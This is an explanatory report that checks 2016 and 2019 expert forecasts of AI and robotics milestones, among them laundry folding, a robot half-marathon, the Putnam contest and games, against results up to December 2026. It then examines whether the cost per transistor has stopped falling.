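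The task has been met, although the event didn't match the question exactly. The race was longer than 5 km, the organisers kept the robots apart from the human runners, and the world's fastest people weren't there. The question also didn't say whether somebody could steer the robot by remote control, though news reports said Honor's winner found its own way. A strict judge could require a 5 km race against elite athletes, but the respondents were estimating when such a win would be feasible, and a robot that is faster than the human record over more than four times the distance could surely win over 5 km.

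Respondents answered the survey between 3 May and 28 June 2016, so the ten-year mark fell weeks after the race. The robot arrived almost exactly on the fixed-probabilities group's median date. The fixed-years group gave it a 30% chance by mid-2026 and 70% by mid-2036. A straight line between those points puts the group's median date in mid-2031, about five years after the robot came. The group still considered a 2026 arrival well within the range of possibility, so the robot's early arrival doesn't count as a miss.

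### Laundry

Robots have been folding laundry in laboratories since before the first survey. In 2010 a two-armed robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded all 50 towels in a test, but took about 25 minutes per towel. In 2022 researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere presented SpeedFolding, a system that folded crumpled garments in under two minutes on average and succeeded 93% of the time. In August 2025 the robot company Figure released a video of its humanoid folding towels without help, though a single demonstration can't show how often the robot fails.

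A faster result came in September 2026. Financial News' *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds* (2026) reports that a company called XYZ cut its folding time from about 50 seconds to about 25, with a 96% success rate. XYZ used a two-armed, wheeled robot made by the Chinese company Galaxea AI.

Most of the gain came from removing delays and from moving the arms more carefully at speed. A robot normally pauses while its model computes the next movement, but XYZ's robot computes it while still making the current one. XYZ tried an existing open-source method for this, but it made movements too large for precise work with fabric, so the company built its own version. The robot also moves its hands quickly but slows them when they are about to grip or release the cloth, because haste causes slips there. XYZ smoothed the movements as well, because small vibrations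 at the end of the arm spoil a fold.

| System | Time per item | Success rate | Well-folded items per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, 2010 (towels) | About 25 minutes | 100% | 2 |
| SpeedFolding, 2022 | Under 2 minutes | 93% | About 28 or more |
| XYZ, September 2026 | About 25 seconds | 96% | About 138 |

The last column is based on the assumption that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one. The garments also differed, so the comparison is rough, but a roughly fivefold gain in four years is too large to be due to the garments alone.

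The question compares a robot with the median shop employee, whose measured folding speed is hard to find. The nearest figure comes from a dataset published in 2020 by Andreas Verleysen and colleagues at Ghent University, who filmed members of the public folding clothes and other textiles. It has about 1,000 folds in 8.5 hours of recordings, or about 31 seconds per fold. The true time could be shorter, because the researchers filmed from several angles and the 8.5 hours may count some folds more than once.

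By this measure, XYZ's robot is about as fast as an ordinary person. People who fold clothes for a living are probably quicker. If a shop employee folds a T-shirt in 15 seconds, which is a guess, the robot would have to cut its time by another 40% to match that.

The robot would also have to fold as well as the employee. XYZ found that the faster robot folded about as neatly as before, with no unwanted wrinkles or bunching, but the company is still developing a way to measure quality. A shop employee also handles jeans, jumpers and buttoned shirts without further training. Physical Intelligence's robots were noticeably worse at folding jeans than T-shirts.

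Nobody has yet shown that a robot can meet the description. Whether the forecast was wrong depends on the group of respondents. The group that gave dates put a 90% chance on the task being feasible by mid-2026. If it still wasn't feasible then, their forecast was too early, though only by a few months so far. The group that gave chances left a 45% chance of this outcome, and its forecast doesn't end for years.

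Later respondents were also more cautious. The table shows the median answers from 2019 for the three tasks that involve assembling or folding things.

| Task in 2019 | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% | Chance within 1 year | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years | People in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry, as in 2016 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 5% | 50% | 80% | 19 and 17 |
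| Assemble any LEGO set, with specialised hardware | 4 | 9 | 14 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 17 and 17 |
| Assemble an IKEA chair faster than the median person | 3 | 5.5 | 10 | 5% | 50% | 90% | 20 and 25 |

Among people who gave dates for laundry, the median date moved back nearly eight years, from late 2021 to autumn 2029, between surveys only about three years apart. Part of the change may come from the stricter test, and part may be chance, since the other group in 2019 gave a median date of autumn 2024. Respondents also disagreed about whether the task had already been done. At least one implied that it had by answering "zero years" for all three probabilities.

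Grace and colleagues surveyed far more people in 2023 than in 2016, and still listed laundry among the tasks with at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The combined median date forecast for laundry in 2016 had already passed by 2023.

### LEGO sets, IKEA chairs and house wiring

The word "any" makes the LEGO question harder than it looks. A robot that could build most sets would still fail if it couldn't handle the ones with gears, string or stickers. Big sets also have thousands of pieces. A robot that placed each piece correctly 99.9% of the time and couldn't fix its mistakes would finish a 1,000-piece set without an error only about 37% of the time.

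Published results are a long way from this. At Carnegie Mellon University, robot arms have built small brick models, including some that an AI system designed from a written description, but they used a tool made specially for handling bricks. In September 2025, the company Generalist AI showed a robot with two ordinary arms copying small structures that a person had just put together. That comes closer to the 2016 wording, which ruled out specialised hardware. But copying a few bricks is much easier than following a printed booklet through hundreds of steps, which would require a robot to find each piece in a heap, press it into place without breaking what is already there, and notice when it has gone wrong.

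The LEGO task is therefore almost certainly unmet, and the median date from the group that gave dates, mid-2026, has passed. Neither group's forecast has failed yet, because the first group's stated range runs to mid-2031 and the other group gave a 57.5% chance of success by mid-2026.

Zhang and colleagues describe researchers as more optimistic about the LEGO task in 2019 than in 2016. But the 2019 question allowed specialised hardware, which makes the task easier and could by itself explain an earlier date. The simple median forecast was ten years in mid-2016 and nine years in autumn 2019, which moves the expected date about two years later. The apparent rise in optimism therefore depends on the method used to combine respondents' individual curves.

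The narrower IKEA question required a fully autonomous robot to assemble a chair correctly, using the standard instructions, faster than the median person. The two groups' median forecasts were autumn 2024 and spring 2025, and both gave a 90% chance that it would happen by autumn 2029.

They may have had a recent success in mind. In 2018 researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore used two industrial arms to assemble the frame of an IKEA chair in 20 minutes and 19 seconds, though the arms were moving for only about nine minutes of that time. But engineers had written out the order of the steps beforehand, so the robot didn't work from the manual. In 2025 other researchers presented Manual2Skill, a system that turns the drawings in furniture manuals into a plan for a robot, using an AI model that can interpret pictures.

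Nobody seems to have combined the two into a robot that reads the booklet and beats a typical person. Epoch AI still put furniture assembly in its lowest category in early 2026. It excluded machines that follow a fixed script, so the 2018 chair didn't raise the rating. The median forecast dates have passed, but the forecast range extends for almost three more years.

The surveys first included house wiring in 2023. The task was for a robot to install the wiring in a new home without further help, given a one-sentence description and the information an electrician would have. VentureBeat gives the forecast as 17 years, or about 2040, making this one of the few tasks that respondents expected to take more than a decade. Robots on building sites can already drill holes in ceilings for cables and pipes. Feeding cable through walls and joining it safely in cramped boxes is much harder, and robots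 still struggle to connect cables inside a computer. The median date is about 14 years away, so the forecast can't be judged yet.

### What could a laboratory do if it tried?

All these verdicts rest partly on public demonstrations, but the 2016 question was about what a laboratory could do if it chose to. A judge therefore has to consider what one of the world's richest laboratories could achieve if it spent a year on folding shirts. XYZ halved its folding time in one project. A much larger company with more robots and recordings might well match a shop employee within a year. If so, the task is already feasible, even though nobody has done it.

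The same difficulty applies to the IKEA chair. The wording would allow a laboratory to train a robot for months on a single model of chair, and it would be surprising if no leading company could do this. But companies have little reason to try, since customers want robots that can assemble whatever they have bought. Under the 2019 test, the task counts as unmet until someone does it.

Running, by contrast, had the advantage of an annual half-marathon for humanoids in Beijing, which gives companies a deadline, publicity and rivals to beat. The first race, in April 2025, shows how hard it is to tell that a task is feasible before a robot has done it. The winning robot, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours and 40 minutes. Anyone judging the race question that day would have said that robots had not met it and were probably years away. Yet twelve months later Honor's robot ran the distance in less than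 a third of that time, so by the survey's definition the task was already feasible at about the time of the first race.

Levermore allowed for this in 2023 with a one-year delay. He compared what laboratories had publicly done by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, with what respondents had expected after five and a half. He judged the laundry, LEGO and race milestones all unmet, and concluded that robotics had moved more slowly than the experts expected. That was a fair reading at the time, although only laundry had reached its median date.

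By the same rule, nobody can finally score the ten-year forecasts until mid-2027. If a robot matches shop employees at folding laundry before then, the task will count as having been feasible by mid-2026, and the forecast for it will no longer look too early.

### How much depends on laundry

The three tasks from 2016 are too few to test calibration seriously, but they show how much one doubtful verdict matters. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) for the probabilities each group gave for mid-2026, with the race counted as met and LEGO as unmet.

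| Task and outcome | Fixed probabilities: chance | Score | Fixed years: chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, met | 50% | 0.25 | 30% | 0.49 |
| LEGO, unmet | 50% | 0.25 | 57.5% | 0.33 |
| Laundry, if unmet | 90% | 0.81 | 55% | 0.30 |
| Laundry, if met | 90% | 0.01 | 55% | 0.20 |
| Average, if laundry is unmet | | 0.44 | | 0.37 |
| Average, if laundry is met | | 0.17 | | 0.34 |

If laundry wasn't feasible by mid-2026, the people who gave chances did somewhat better, though both groups did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. If it was feasible, the people who gave dates did much better. Which way of asking looks more accurate therefore depends on a judgement about a few seconds per T-shirt.

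Whether one or two of the three tasks are now feasible, the forecasts don't show a strong tendency to expect too much. The first group's probabilities add up to an expected 1.9 feasible tasks, and the second group's to about 1.4. If the tasks were independent, even the first group's figures would give a 30% chance that no more than one would be feasible by now.

The researchers were further off about which task would come first. Both groups thought laundry was more likely than the race to be feasible by 2026, and the combined forecast put laundry about six years before the race. If the laundry task is still unmet, the race came first. The first group's figures put the chance of the race, but not laundry, being feasible by now at only 2.5%.

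The reversal makes sense in hindsight. Stiff legs on hard ground are fairly easy to model, so developers can train a robot to run in a simulation, where thousands of copies practise at once. Cloth folds and stretches in too many ways for that to work as well, so robots have to learn from slower practice on real garments. The respondents may have made the mistake that Moravec's paradox describes and judged the tasks by how hard people find them, since almost any adult can fold a shirt but almost nobody can run at record speed.

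## Did the non-physical tasks in the same surveys arrive early?

Taken together, the non-physical tasks arrived about when the 2016 respondents who gave dates expected, and sooner than those who gave probabilities expected. But the timing varied widely between tasks. AI reached two milestones in mathematics decades before their median dates, while most of the computer-game tasks, which researchers had thought fairly easy, are late or still to come.

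The survey had 29 non-physical tasks as well as laundry, LEGO and the race, and the same pool of people forecast all 32.

### Two earlier scorings

Levermore (2023) scored all 32 tasks. The respondents' dates implied that about nine would be feasible by February 2023. Levermore counted ten, with a 90% range of 7 to 15 because many of the verdicts were debatable. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

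Levermore also found that the score would have worsened to 0.27 if every date had been 1.5 times as far away, and to 0.29 if every date had been two-thirds as far away. That is decent evidence that the dates weren't strongly biased toward being too early or too late. Shuffling the dates among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31, so the respondents also had some idea of which tasks would come first.

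These differences are small enough for a single verdict to matter. Two days after publishing an original score of 0.19, Levermore changed two verdicts, deciding that AI had not yet beaten the best players of the video game StarCraft 2 but could explain a game-playing machine's moves to a layman. The number of tasks judged achieved stayed at ten. Respondents' dates implied roughly a 50% chance for StarCraft, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. They implied about a 10% chance for the explanations, so that task's score rose from 0.01 to 0.81. That change alone added 0.025 to the average.

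Zhang and colleagues found fewer successes. They counted two tasks done by January 2022, poker and Atari games, while the 2016 forecasts implied 3.92, with a 95% range of 1 to 7. At least two tasks were done by then in about 95% of their 10,000 simulated outcomes, so two is a low count, but not low enough to show that the surveyed researchers were too optimistic.

The two scorings differ partly because ChatGPT and Whisper, OpenAI's speech transcriber, were released in the 13 months between them. Zhang and colleagues also covered only 20 of the 32 tasks, which left out half of Levermore's ten successes, including answering factual questions. And they wanted a public result on the task itself. They thought language models might already be able to write a good history essay, but knew of nobody who had tested this. Levermore accepted looser evidence for language tasks, but not for Atari games,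 so poker is the only task both scorings count as done.

### All 32 tasks in December 2026

The table updates the count. Each range runs from the median 10% date to the median 90% date among respondents who gave dates, as AI Impacts lists them. A task counts as done if someone has publicly done it or something very close to it.

| Result | Fairly clear | Doubtful | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast miss: done before the 10% date | Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | Beat professional testers at all Atari games; prove publishable theorems | 3 |
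| Hit: done within the range | Translate text; group images of unfamiliar objects; transcribe speech; write simple Python code; answer factoid questions; answer open-ended questions; answer questions with no settled answer; write a school history essay; win at poker; win the 5 km race | Phone banking; recognise an object seen once; show a filmed scene from a new angle; read aloud like a voice actor; imitate an artist's new song; learn to sort long lists; explain a game's moves; work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 18 |
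| Slow miss: not done by the 90% date | Beat the best players at Angry Birds | Beat the best StarCraft players; beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice; fold laundry | 4 |
| Open: not done, but the 90% date is still ahead | Assemble any LEGO set; beat the best Go players after no more practice than they have had | Translate a newly discovered language; translate speech after learning only from subtitled films; pick up any computer game in ten minutes; write a Top 40 song; write a bestseller | 7 |

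This gives 21 tasks done. The total would be 11 if every doubtful task were counted as not done, and 29 if every one were counted as done. Some of the doubt comes from the wording. The question about sorting, for example, was about a neural network that works out a method for itself, but much of the evidence comes from other kinds of program. In other cases nobody has run the exact test. An AI-generated song, "Walk My Walk", topped Billboard's chart of country downloads in November 2025, but a few thousand sales can be enough to top that chart, and the main Top 40 is much harder to reach.

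AI did some of the tasks close to the median forecast date. Researchers gave AI a 50% chance of succeeding at poker within three years, and a program called Pluribus beat elite professionals after three years and a month. They gave the history essay the same chance within seven years. A little under seven years later, OpenAI's GPT-4 earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays.

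### What came before the 10% date?

The Putnam contest, a very hard mathematics exam for North American undergraduates, is the clearest case of AI doing a task earlier than forecast. Respondents who gave dates put the chance of success at 10% by mid-2031, 50% by mid-2051 and 90% by mid-2071. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human scored 90. The report came five and a half years before the 10% date and more than 25 years before the 50% date.

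The 2024 questions had been public for a year by then, but AI now does just as well on new ones. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned full marks at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The best models had scored 35 out of 42 a year earlier. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*, a news agency report, says a second Chinese company's model also scored 100%.

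Researchers had already revised their forecasts for the Putnam competition by 2019. In that year's survey, the median answers were a 10% chance by autumn 2024 and a 50% chance by spring 2032, so the result matched their forecasts.

The task about theorems is harder to judge. It required machines to prove theorems worthy of top journals "routinely and autonomously", and to come up with the theorems. The 10% date was mid-2026 and the median date was mid-2066. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in a test called First Proof in June 2026. Palazzolo reports in *How OpenAI Beat Math* that OpenAI has released 722 research papers with solutions that AI found.

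Solving problems at that rate is routine. But solving a problem that somebody else has posed isn't the same as thinking of a theorem, so a strict judge could still say the task hasn't been done. The timing is also close. A laboratory that can do this in late 2026 was probably within a year of doing it in early 2026, so the task may have become feasible just before the 10% date. Either way, the median date was about 40 years too late. The 2019 forecast is easier to score because its respondents gave a 10% date of autumn 2029. If the task counts as done, it is a fast miss for that survey too, even under its stricter test.

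The Atari milestone arrived early by a smaller margin. In March 2020, DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard set, 14 months before the 10% date. In autumn 2019, researchers who gave dates had put a 10% chance on this happening within two years.

The question was about "all Atari games", and there are hundreds. In *Atari early*, Grace (2020) thought the task was probably feasible anyway. The benchmark's developers had chosen 50 of its games at random from 123 suitable ones, so success on the whole benchmark suggests that the remaining games wouldn't be much harder. Levermore's stricter verdict is understandable, but Grace's argument fits the survey's test of feasibility better.

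One of the doubtful hits may also have arrived earlier than forecast. The task was to watch a short video of a scene and produce a realistic video of it from a very different angle. In March 2020, researchers published NeRF, which builds a three-dimensional model from photographs and renders convincing new views. That was more than a year before mid-2021, the date by which forecasters gave the task a 10% chance of being achieved. But early versions of NeRF worked best for views close to the original photographs, while the task required a very different angle.

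### Which tasks are overdue?

Nine of the 32 tasks had a 90% date that has now passed.

| Task | 50% date | 90% date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | Mid-2019 | Late 2021 | Done in July 2019 |
| Angry Birds | Mid-2020 | Mid-2022 | Not done, as far as the public record shows |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | Late 2020 | Late 2022 | Done by February 2023, so feasible in time |
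| Factoid questions | Mid-2021 | Mid-2026 | Done by February 2023 |
| Sort long lists | Mid-2021 | Mid-2026 | Done, on a loose reading |
| StarCraft | Mid-2021 | Mid-2026 | Close in 2019, but no convincing win over the best |
| Atari after 20 minutes | Mid-2021 | Mid-2026 | Not shown |
| Laundry | Late 2021 | Mid-2026 | Probably not done |
| Phone banking | Mid-2022 | Mid-2026 | Probably feasible |

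Angry Birds was the task researchers were most confident about. Players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks, and AI programs have competed in an annual contest that includes matches against people. Zhang and colleagues note that university teams, which have far less computing power than the big companies, won the contest in most years. The contest's organisers thought deep learning was badly suited to the problem. A simpler explanation is that no leading laboratory tried very hard. According to Grace, the contest's website cited the survey as a reason to do better, so the forecast may have slightly affected the outcome.

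StarCraft came much closer. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the game's European server in 2019, but it didn't reliably beat the best, and DeepMind turned to other problems. It would be surprising if a leading laboratory today couldn't build a system that reliably beats them within a year. If one could, the task was feasible in time and the forecast was right.

The task with 20 minutes of practice tests how fast a machine learns. In 2021 a system called EfficientZero beat the usual human scores on about half of 26 Atari games after two hours of play. That is six times the practice allowed, but the human scores come from experienced testers, and the task requires only playing better than a novice. AI may therefore be close to this standard or already past it.

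Phone banking could be a fifth task on which AI has progressed more slowly than forecast. In August 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a decision to cut 45 jobs that its new voice bot was supposed to make unnecessary. One bank's trouble with one bot doesn't show what the best laboratory could build, and voice systems have improved since. But bank customers make many odd requests and are easily annoyed.

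If the forecasts were well calibrated, about one of these nine tasks would be unmet. If the tasks were also independent, there would be a 61% chance of at least one unmet task and a less than 1% chance of four or more. Missing Angry Birds alone would therefore not suggest poor calibration. Whether the nine forecasts look well calibrated depends on StarCraft, Atari and laundry, and a public success before mid-2027 could still show that any of these three was feasible by its 90% date.

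If the forecasts were calibrated, about three tasks would have arrived before the early end of their ranges by now. The table has one clear case and two doubtful ones, so the early ends were about right. The late ends may have been too optimistic. A simple count can mislead, though, while many of the ranges have not yet ended.

### Mathematics ran ahead and games fell behind

Levermore thought in 2023 that text and code had progressed faster than researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly. The record is now longer, which allows a better test. The next table compares the number of tasks done with the number each group of respondents expected. For respondents who gave dates, the expected number is interpolated linearly between their answers, and for those who gave probabilities, it is the sum of their ten-year probabilities. Phone banking and explaining a game's moves count as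 text.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Expected by December 2026, from dates | Expected by mid-2026, from chances | Done by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and code | 10 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 8 |
| Sound, images and video | 8 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Mathematics, science and sorting | 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Games | 7 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Physical tasks | 3 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 |
| All | 32 | 19.0 | 12.9 | 21 |

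The expected total depended heavily on the form of the question. People who gave dates expected AI to have done 19 tasks, close to the 21 it has done, while people who gave chances expected about 13. Taken alone, the dates would suggest that machine learning researchers are well calibrated overall, and the chances would suggest that they underestimate progress. Neither result can be treated as the only correct measure of what researchers believed.

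Levermore's observation about text and code is still correct. The evidence is strongest in the forecasts of people who gave probabilities, since AI has done more than twice as many of the text and code tasks as they expected. AI is further ahead of the forecasts in mathematics, but this was hard to see in early 2023, when Levermore counted both the Putnam contest and publishable theorems as not yet achieved.

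Games lagged more than physical tasks did. AI has done two of the seven game tasks, compared with about five expected from the forecast dates. Since games are not physical, clumsy robot hands and shortages of robot data can't fully explain late arrivals. AI has done 18 of the other 22 non-physical tasks, compared with about 12 expected from the forecast dates and 8 from the forecast chances.

Part of the apparent lag in games may exist only because few laboratories were still working on them, probably because their interests had changed. Games were a favourite testing ground for AI in 2016, just after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. By the early 2020s the leading companies were putting most of their effort into language models, which they could sell.

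Another reason is that three of the five unmet game tasks limit practice. For one, the survey asked when a machine would beat the best Go players after playing only as many games as they had. AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee about 50,000 in his life. The other two allowed 10 or 20 minutes with a new game. AI has advanced fastest where developers can supply huge numbers of examples or where a computer can check the answer, as it can for much of mathematics and code. Neither helps much when practice is strictly limited.

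Practice is also scarce for laundry and plentiful for the robot race. Dividing tasks by how much practice is available may therefore fit the record better than dividing them by whether they are physical. This explanation was made after the fact from a few tasks, and it has exceptions. For example, today's models can often recognise an object after seeing one picture of it, though they have first learned from a great many other pictures.

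### Why did later surveys give later dates?

Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later. Much of this shift would have happened even if progress had not been slow.

The forecast date for a task that nobody has done should move later as the years pass, as the date for truck driving did. For tasks that AI has already done, the survey method produces dates that are too late. The organisers kept every task from 2016, whether or not they thought somebody had achieved it, and fitted curves that start at the date of the survey, so the 50% date had to fall after it. Poker is the clearest example, because Pluribus won in 2019, close to the date that researchers had expected in 2016, but the 2023 survey could only produce a later date.

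Respondents could have answered "zero years" for tasks they thought were already done, which would have kept the dates close to the survey date, but many evidently didn't. They may have applied the descriptions strictly, or may not have followed progress outside their own specialities. Either would be a reason to be careful with the dates, but neither would mean that AI had progressed more slowly than people expected in 2016.

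Other comparisons show the opposite. Zhang and colleagues found that 13 of 18 forecasts had moved earlier between 2016 and 2019, even though their survey had the stricter test. The date for a bestselling novel moved almost 25 years earlier, and the date for the Putnam contest moved 29 years earlier. To combine the answers, they took the median of the respondents' curves, whereas Grace and colleagues took the average, which gives more weight to people who expect something to take a century.

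Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, 21 of 32 forecasts moved earlier, and the average shift across all the tasks was one year earlier. This comparison is more reliable because the questions and the method were the same. It is also more informative, because respondents who had learned nothing new would have given later dates for tasks that AI still could not do.

Even then, the respondents got an important ordering wrong. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. AI has since solved hundreds of research problems, but it still isn't clear that it can write a bestseller.

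## Has the cost of a transistor stopped falling?

For decades, the cost of a transistor, the tiny switch that computer chips are built from, fell by about 20–30% a year. Since about 2012 it has fallen much more slowly, and for the newest generation of chips it is roughly flat. Forecasters who assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper often extended the older trend. Their forecasts can be checked against prices, but economists and chipmakers disagree about how to interpret the prices.

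### What Moore predicted

The trend is called Moore's law after Gordon Moore. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), written before he co-founded the chipmaker Intel, starts with the cost of each component. A simple chip needed a piece of silicon and a package whether it held five components or fifty, so adding components made each one cheaper. But more complex circuits were more likely to contain a fault, and beyond some point the cost of wasted chips exceeded the savings from adding components.

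In 1965 the cheapest design had about 50 components. Moore observed that this number had roughly doubled every year and saw no reason for the pace to change for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970, a drop of about 37% a year. He gave no probabilities, but he was sure about the short term and called the longer term "a bit more uncertain".

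The forecast of component counts held up well. Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that they had risen about 65,000-fold since the technology began. The lines on a chip had narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5, which makes room for about 25 times as many components in the same area. Larger chips and better layouts accounted for much of the remaining increase. Moore then lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. People who later extended his curve for half a century made a much bolder forecast than he had.

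### Four trends with one name

People use "Moore's law" for at least four trends, which have not moved together.

| Trend | What happened |
|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Still rising, but more slowly |
| Clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes per second | Rose quickly until about 2004, then stalled near 4 billion (4 gigahertz) |
| Energy per operation | Still falling, but more slowly than transistors shrink |
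| Cost per transistor | Fell by 20–30% a year until about 2012, and much more slowly since |

On the first trend, TechSpot's *Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger says Moore's Law isn't dead* quotes Intel's then chief executive as saying that a doubling now took about three years instead of two.

Clock speeds stopped rising because of heat. In theory, a transistor that is 30% shorter can switch about 40% faster and use half the power, so twice as many can fit on a chip without making it hotter. By about 2004, power per transistor was no longer falling fast enough, and faster chips would have needed expensive cooling. Manufacturers instead used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip, which helps only when software can divide its work among them.

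Flamm (2018) found in *Measuring Moore's Law* that the speed of Intel's desktop processors on one set of standard tests rose by 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, by 33% a year until 2004 and by 17% a year from 2005 to 2016. Transistors were still getting cheaper for much of that last period, so a forecaster who correctly predicted their cost could still have greatly overestimated processor speed.

### How to work out the cost

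Factories make hundreds of chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The basic formula is:

cost per transistor = cost of a processed wafer ÷ number of working transistors on it

For decades, each generation of manufacturing technology shrank the smallest features by about 30%, which halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). The cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly, because manufacturers periodically moved to larger wafers. The cost of a transistor therefore roughly halved with each generation. Flamm calculates that this meant a fall of 21% a year when generations came every three years, and almost 30% a year after the mid-1990s, when they came every two.

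The saving disappears if wafer prices rise as fast as transistor density. Suppose an old wafer costs $5,000 and holds 1 trillion working transistors, so a billion cost $5. The next generation fits 1.6 times as many on a wafer, but the wafer costs 1.6 times as much, or $8,000, so a billion still cost $5. If the share of chips that work also drops from 90% to 80%, a billion working transistors cost about $5.63.

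The formula leaves out the cost of designing a chip and of making its masks, the patterned plates that factories use to print the circuit. According to Flamm's figures, a set of masks cost less than $1 million in 2001 and $10–18 million for the 14-nanometre generation of the mid-2010s. At $15 million, the masks add $3,000 to the cost of each wafer for a customer that needs 5,000 wafers, and $150 for one that needs 100,000. The cost per transistor can therefore follow different trends for small and large companies using the same technology.

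### The dispute over 28 nanometres

The 28-nanometre generation of chips entered volume production in about 2011. (Generation names began as measurements but are now mostly labels.) In 2014 Zvi Or-Bach, head of MonolithIC 3D, argued that 28 nanometres was the last generation to make transistors cheaper. His company's blog post, which Design-Reuse (2014) carried, predicted that in most cases the same chip would cost more to make with newer technology.

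Nearly ten years later, in December 2023, Google's head of chip packaging, Milind Shah, supported the claim at an industry conference, according to TechSpot's *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years*. Each generation of chips had once cut the cost of a transistor by about 30%, but Shah said this had stalled at 28 nanometres. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes his chart, which shows the cost of 100 million logic gates (small groups of transistors) as flat or rising since that generation.

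There is less independent evidence for the stall than the number of charts suggests. *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm* (Sekar, 2016) supported Or-Bach with a table from the consulting firm IBS, but it appeared on the blog of MonolithIC 3D, which had a commercial interest in the claim because it works on stacking circuits as an alternative to shrinking them. According to Cadence, which makes chip-design software, Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM said that all the charts of rising costs came from a single IBS report, which used a model because foundries, the factories that make other companies' chips, publish so little.

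Customers' behaviour is better evidence. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom complained publicly that costs at the foundries had stopped falling as they used to. Nvidia and AMD skipped the next generation and kept designing graphics chips for 28 nanometres for five years. A marketing director at Samsung's foundry said in 2015 that the cost per transistor had gone up at 14 nanometres. Some of this probably reflected design and mask costs, which Flamm thinks the IBS figures include.

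Two Nvidia graphics chips of nearly the same size suggest that the cost of a transistor kept falling after the 28-nanometre generation. The largest 28-nanometre chip of 2015 has 8 billion transistors on 601 square millimetres. Its 5-nanometre successor from 2022 has 76 billion on about 608, which is 9.4 times the density. A 28-nanometre wafer sold for roughly $3,000, so a 5-nanometre wafer would have to cost about $28,000 for the price of a transistor to stay flat. Even the later 3-nanometre wafers sell for slightly less than that. If the 5-nanometre wafer cost $17,000, a rough figure for the early 2020s, transistors became about 40% cheaper in seven years, or 7% a year. Shah's flat line could still be right for a customer with high design costs or many faulty chips, but for a large customer it is more accurate to say that the decline has slowed greatly.

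### Wafer prices in 2025 and 2026

The cost of a transistor does look flat between the 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre processes of TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. In late 2025 TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed supply-chain reports that TSMC charged $25,000–27,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer and about $30,000 for a 2-nanometre one, and mentioned an earlier rumour of a 50% increase. TSMC advertises about 15% more transistors in the same area for this step. It advertises a further 7–10% for the following generation, A16, for which Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* gives a rumoured wafer price of $45,000.

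| Step | Wafer price | Density | Price per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 nanometres, supply-chain reports | Up 11–20% | Up 15% | From 3% lower to 4% higher |
| 3 to 2 nanometres, earlier rumour | Up 50% | Up 15% | 30% higher |
| 2 nanometres to A16, rumour | Up 50% | Up 7–10% | 36–40% higher |

The first row is the most believable, though TSMC doesn't publish its prices and large customers negotiate their own.

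A foundry's price also includes its profit. TSMC's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the investor site Webull. It was about 50% in 2014. At the 2026 margin, a wafer that sells for $30,000 costs about $9,700 to make, and at the 2014 margin it would sell for about $19,400. New technologies usually earn lower margins than the company's average at first, so the real price difference is probably smaller. Still, TSMC's pricing power accounts for some of what customers experience as the end of cheaper transistors.

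Transistors can become cheaper in real terms even when their dollar price doesn't fall. Hutcheson argues in *Moore's Law broken?* that if density grows by only 7% while general inflation adds 8.2% to costs over two years, transistors must become more expensive. Their dollar price would rise by about 1%, but they would still become about 7% cheaper relative to everything else people buy. US consumer prices rose by about a third between 2014 and 2024, so a transistor whose dollar price stayed the same became about a quarter cheaper in real terms. That is a fall of under 3% a year, a small fraction of the old rate.

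### Intel's contrary figures

Intel was the main company to deny that the cost of a transistor had stopped falling. In *Moore's Law*, Holt (2016), the head of Intel's manufacturing group, accepts that each square millimetre of silicon was getting more expensive at an accelerating rate. But Holt argues that Intel had more than made up for this by packing transistors more tightly, so that each one kept getting cheaper.

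However, the charts Intel presented to investors in 2012 and 2015 show the cost per transistor still falling. Flamm measured the curves to calculate the yearly decline.

| Generation and year | Fall per year, 2012 chart | Fall per year, 2015 chart |
|---|---|---|
| 65 nanometres, 2006 | 30% | 16% |
| 45 nanometres, 2007 | 28% | 18% |
| 32 nanometres, 2010 | 18% | 14% |
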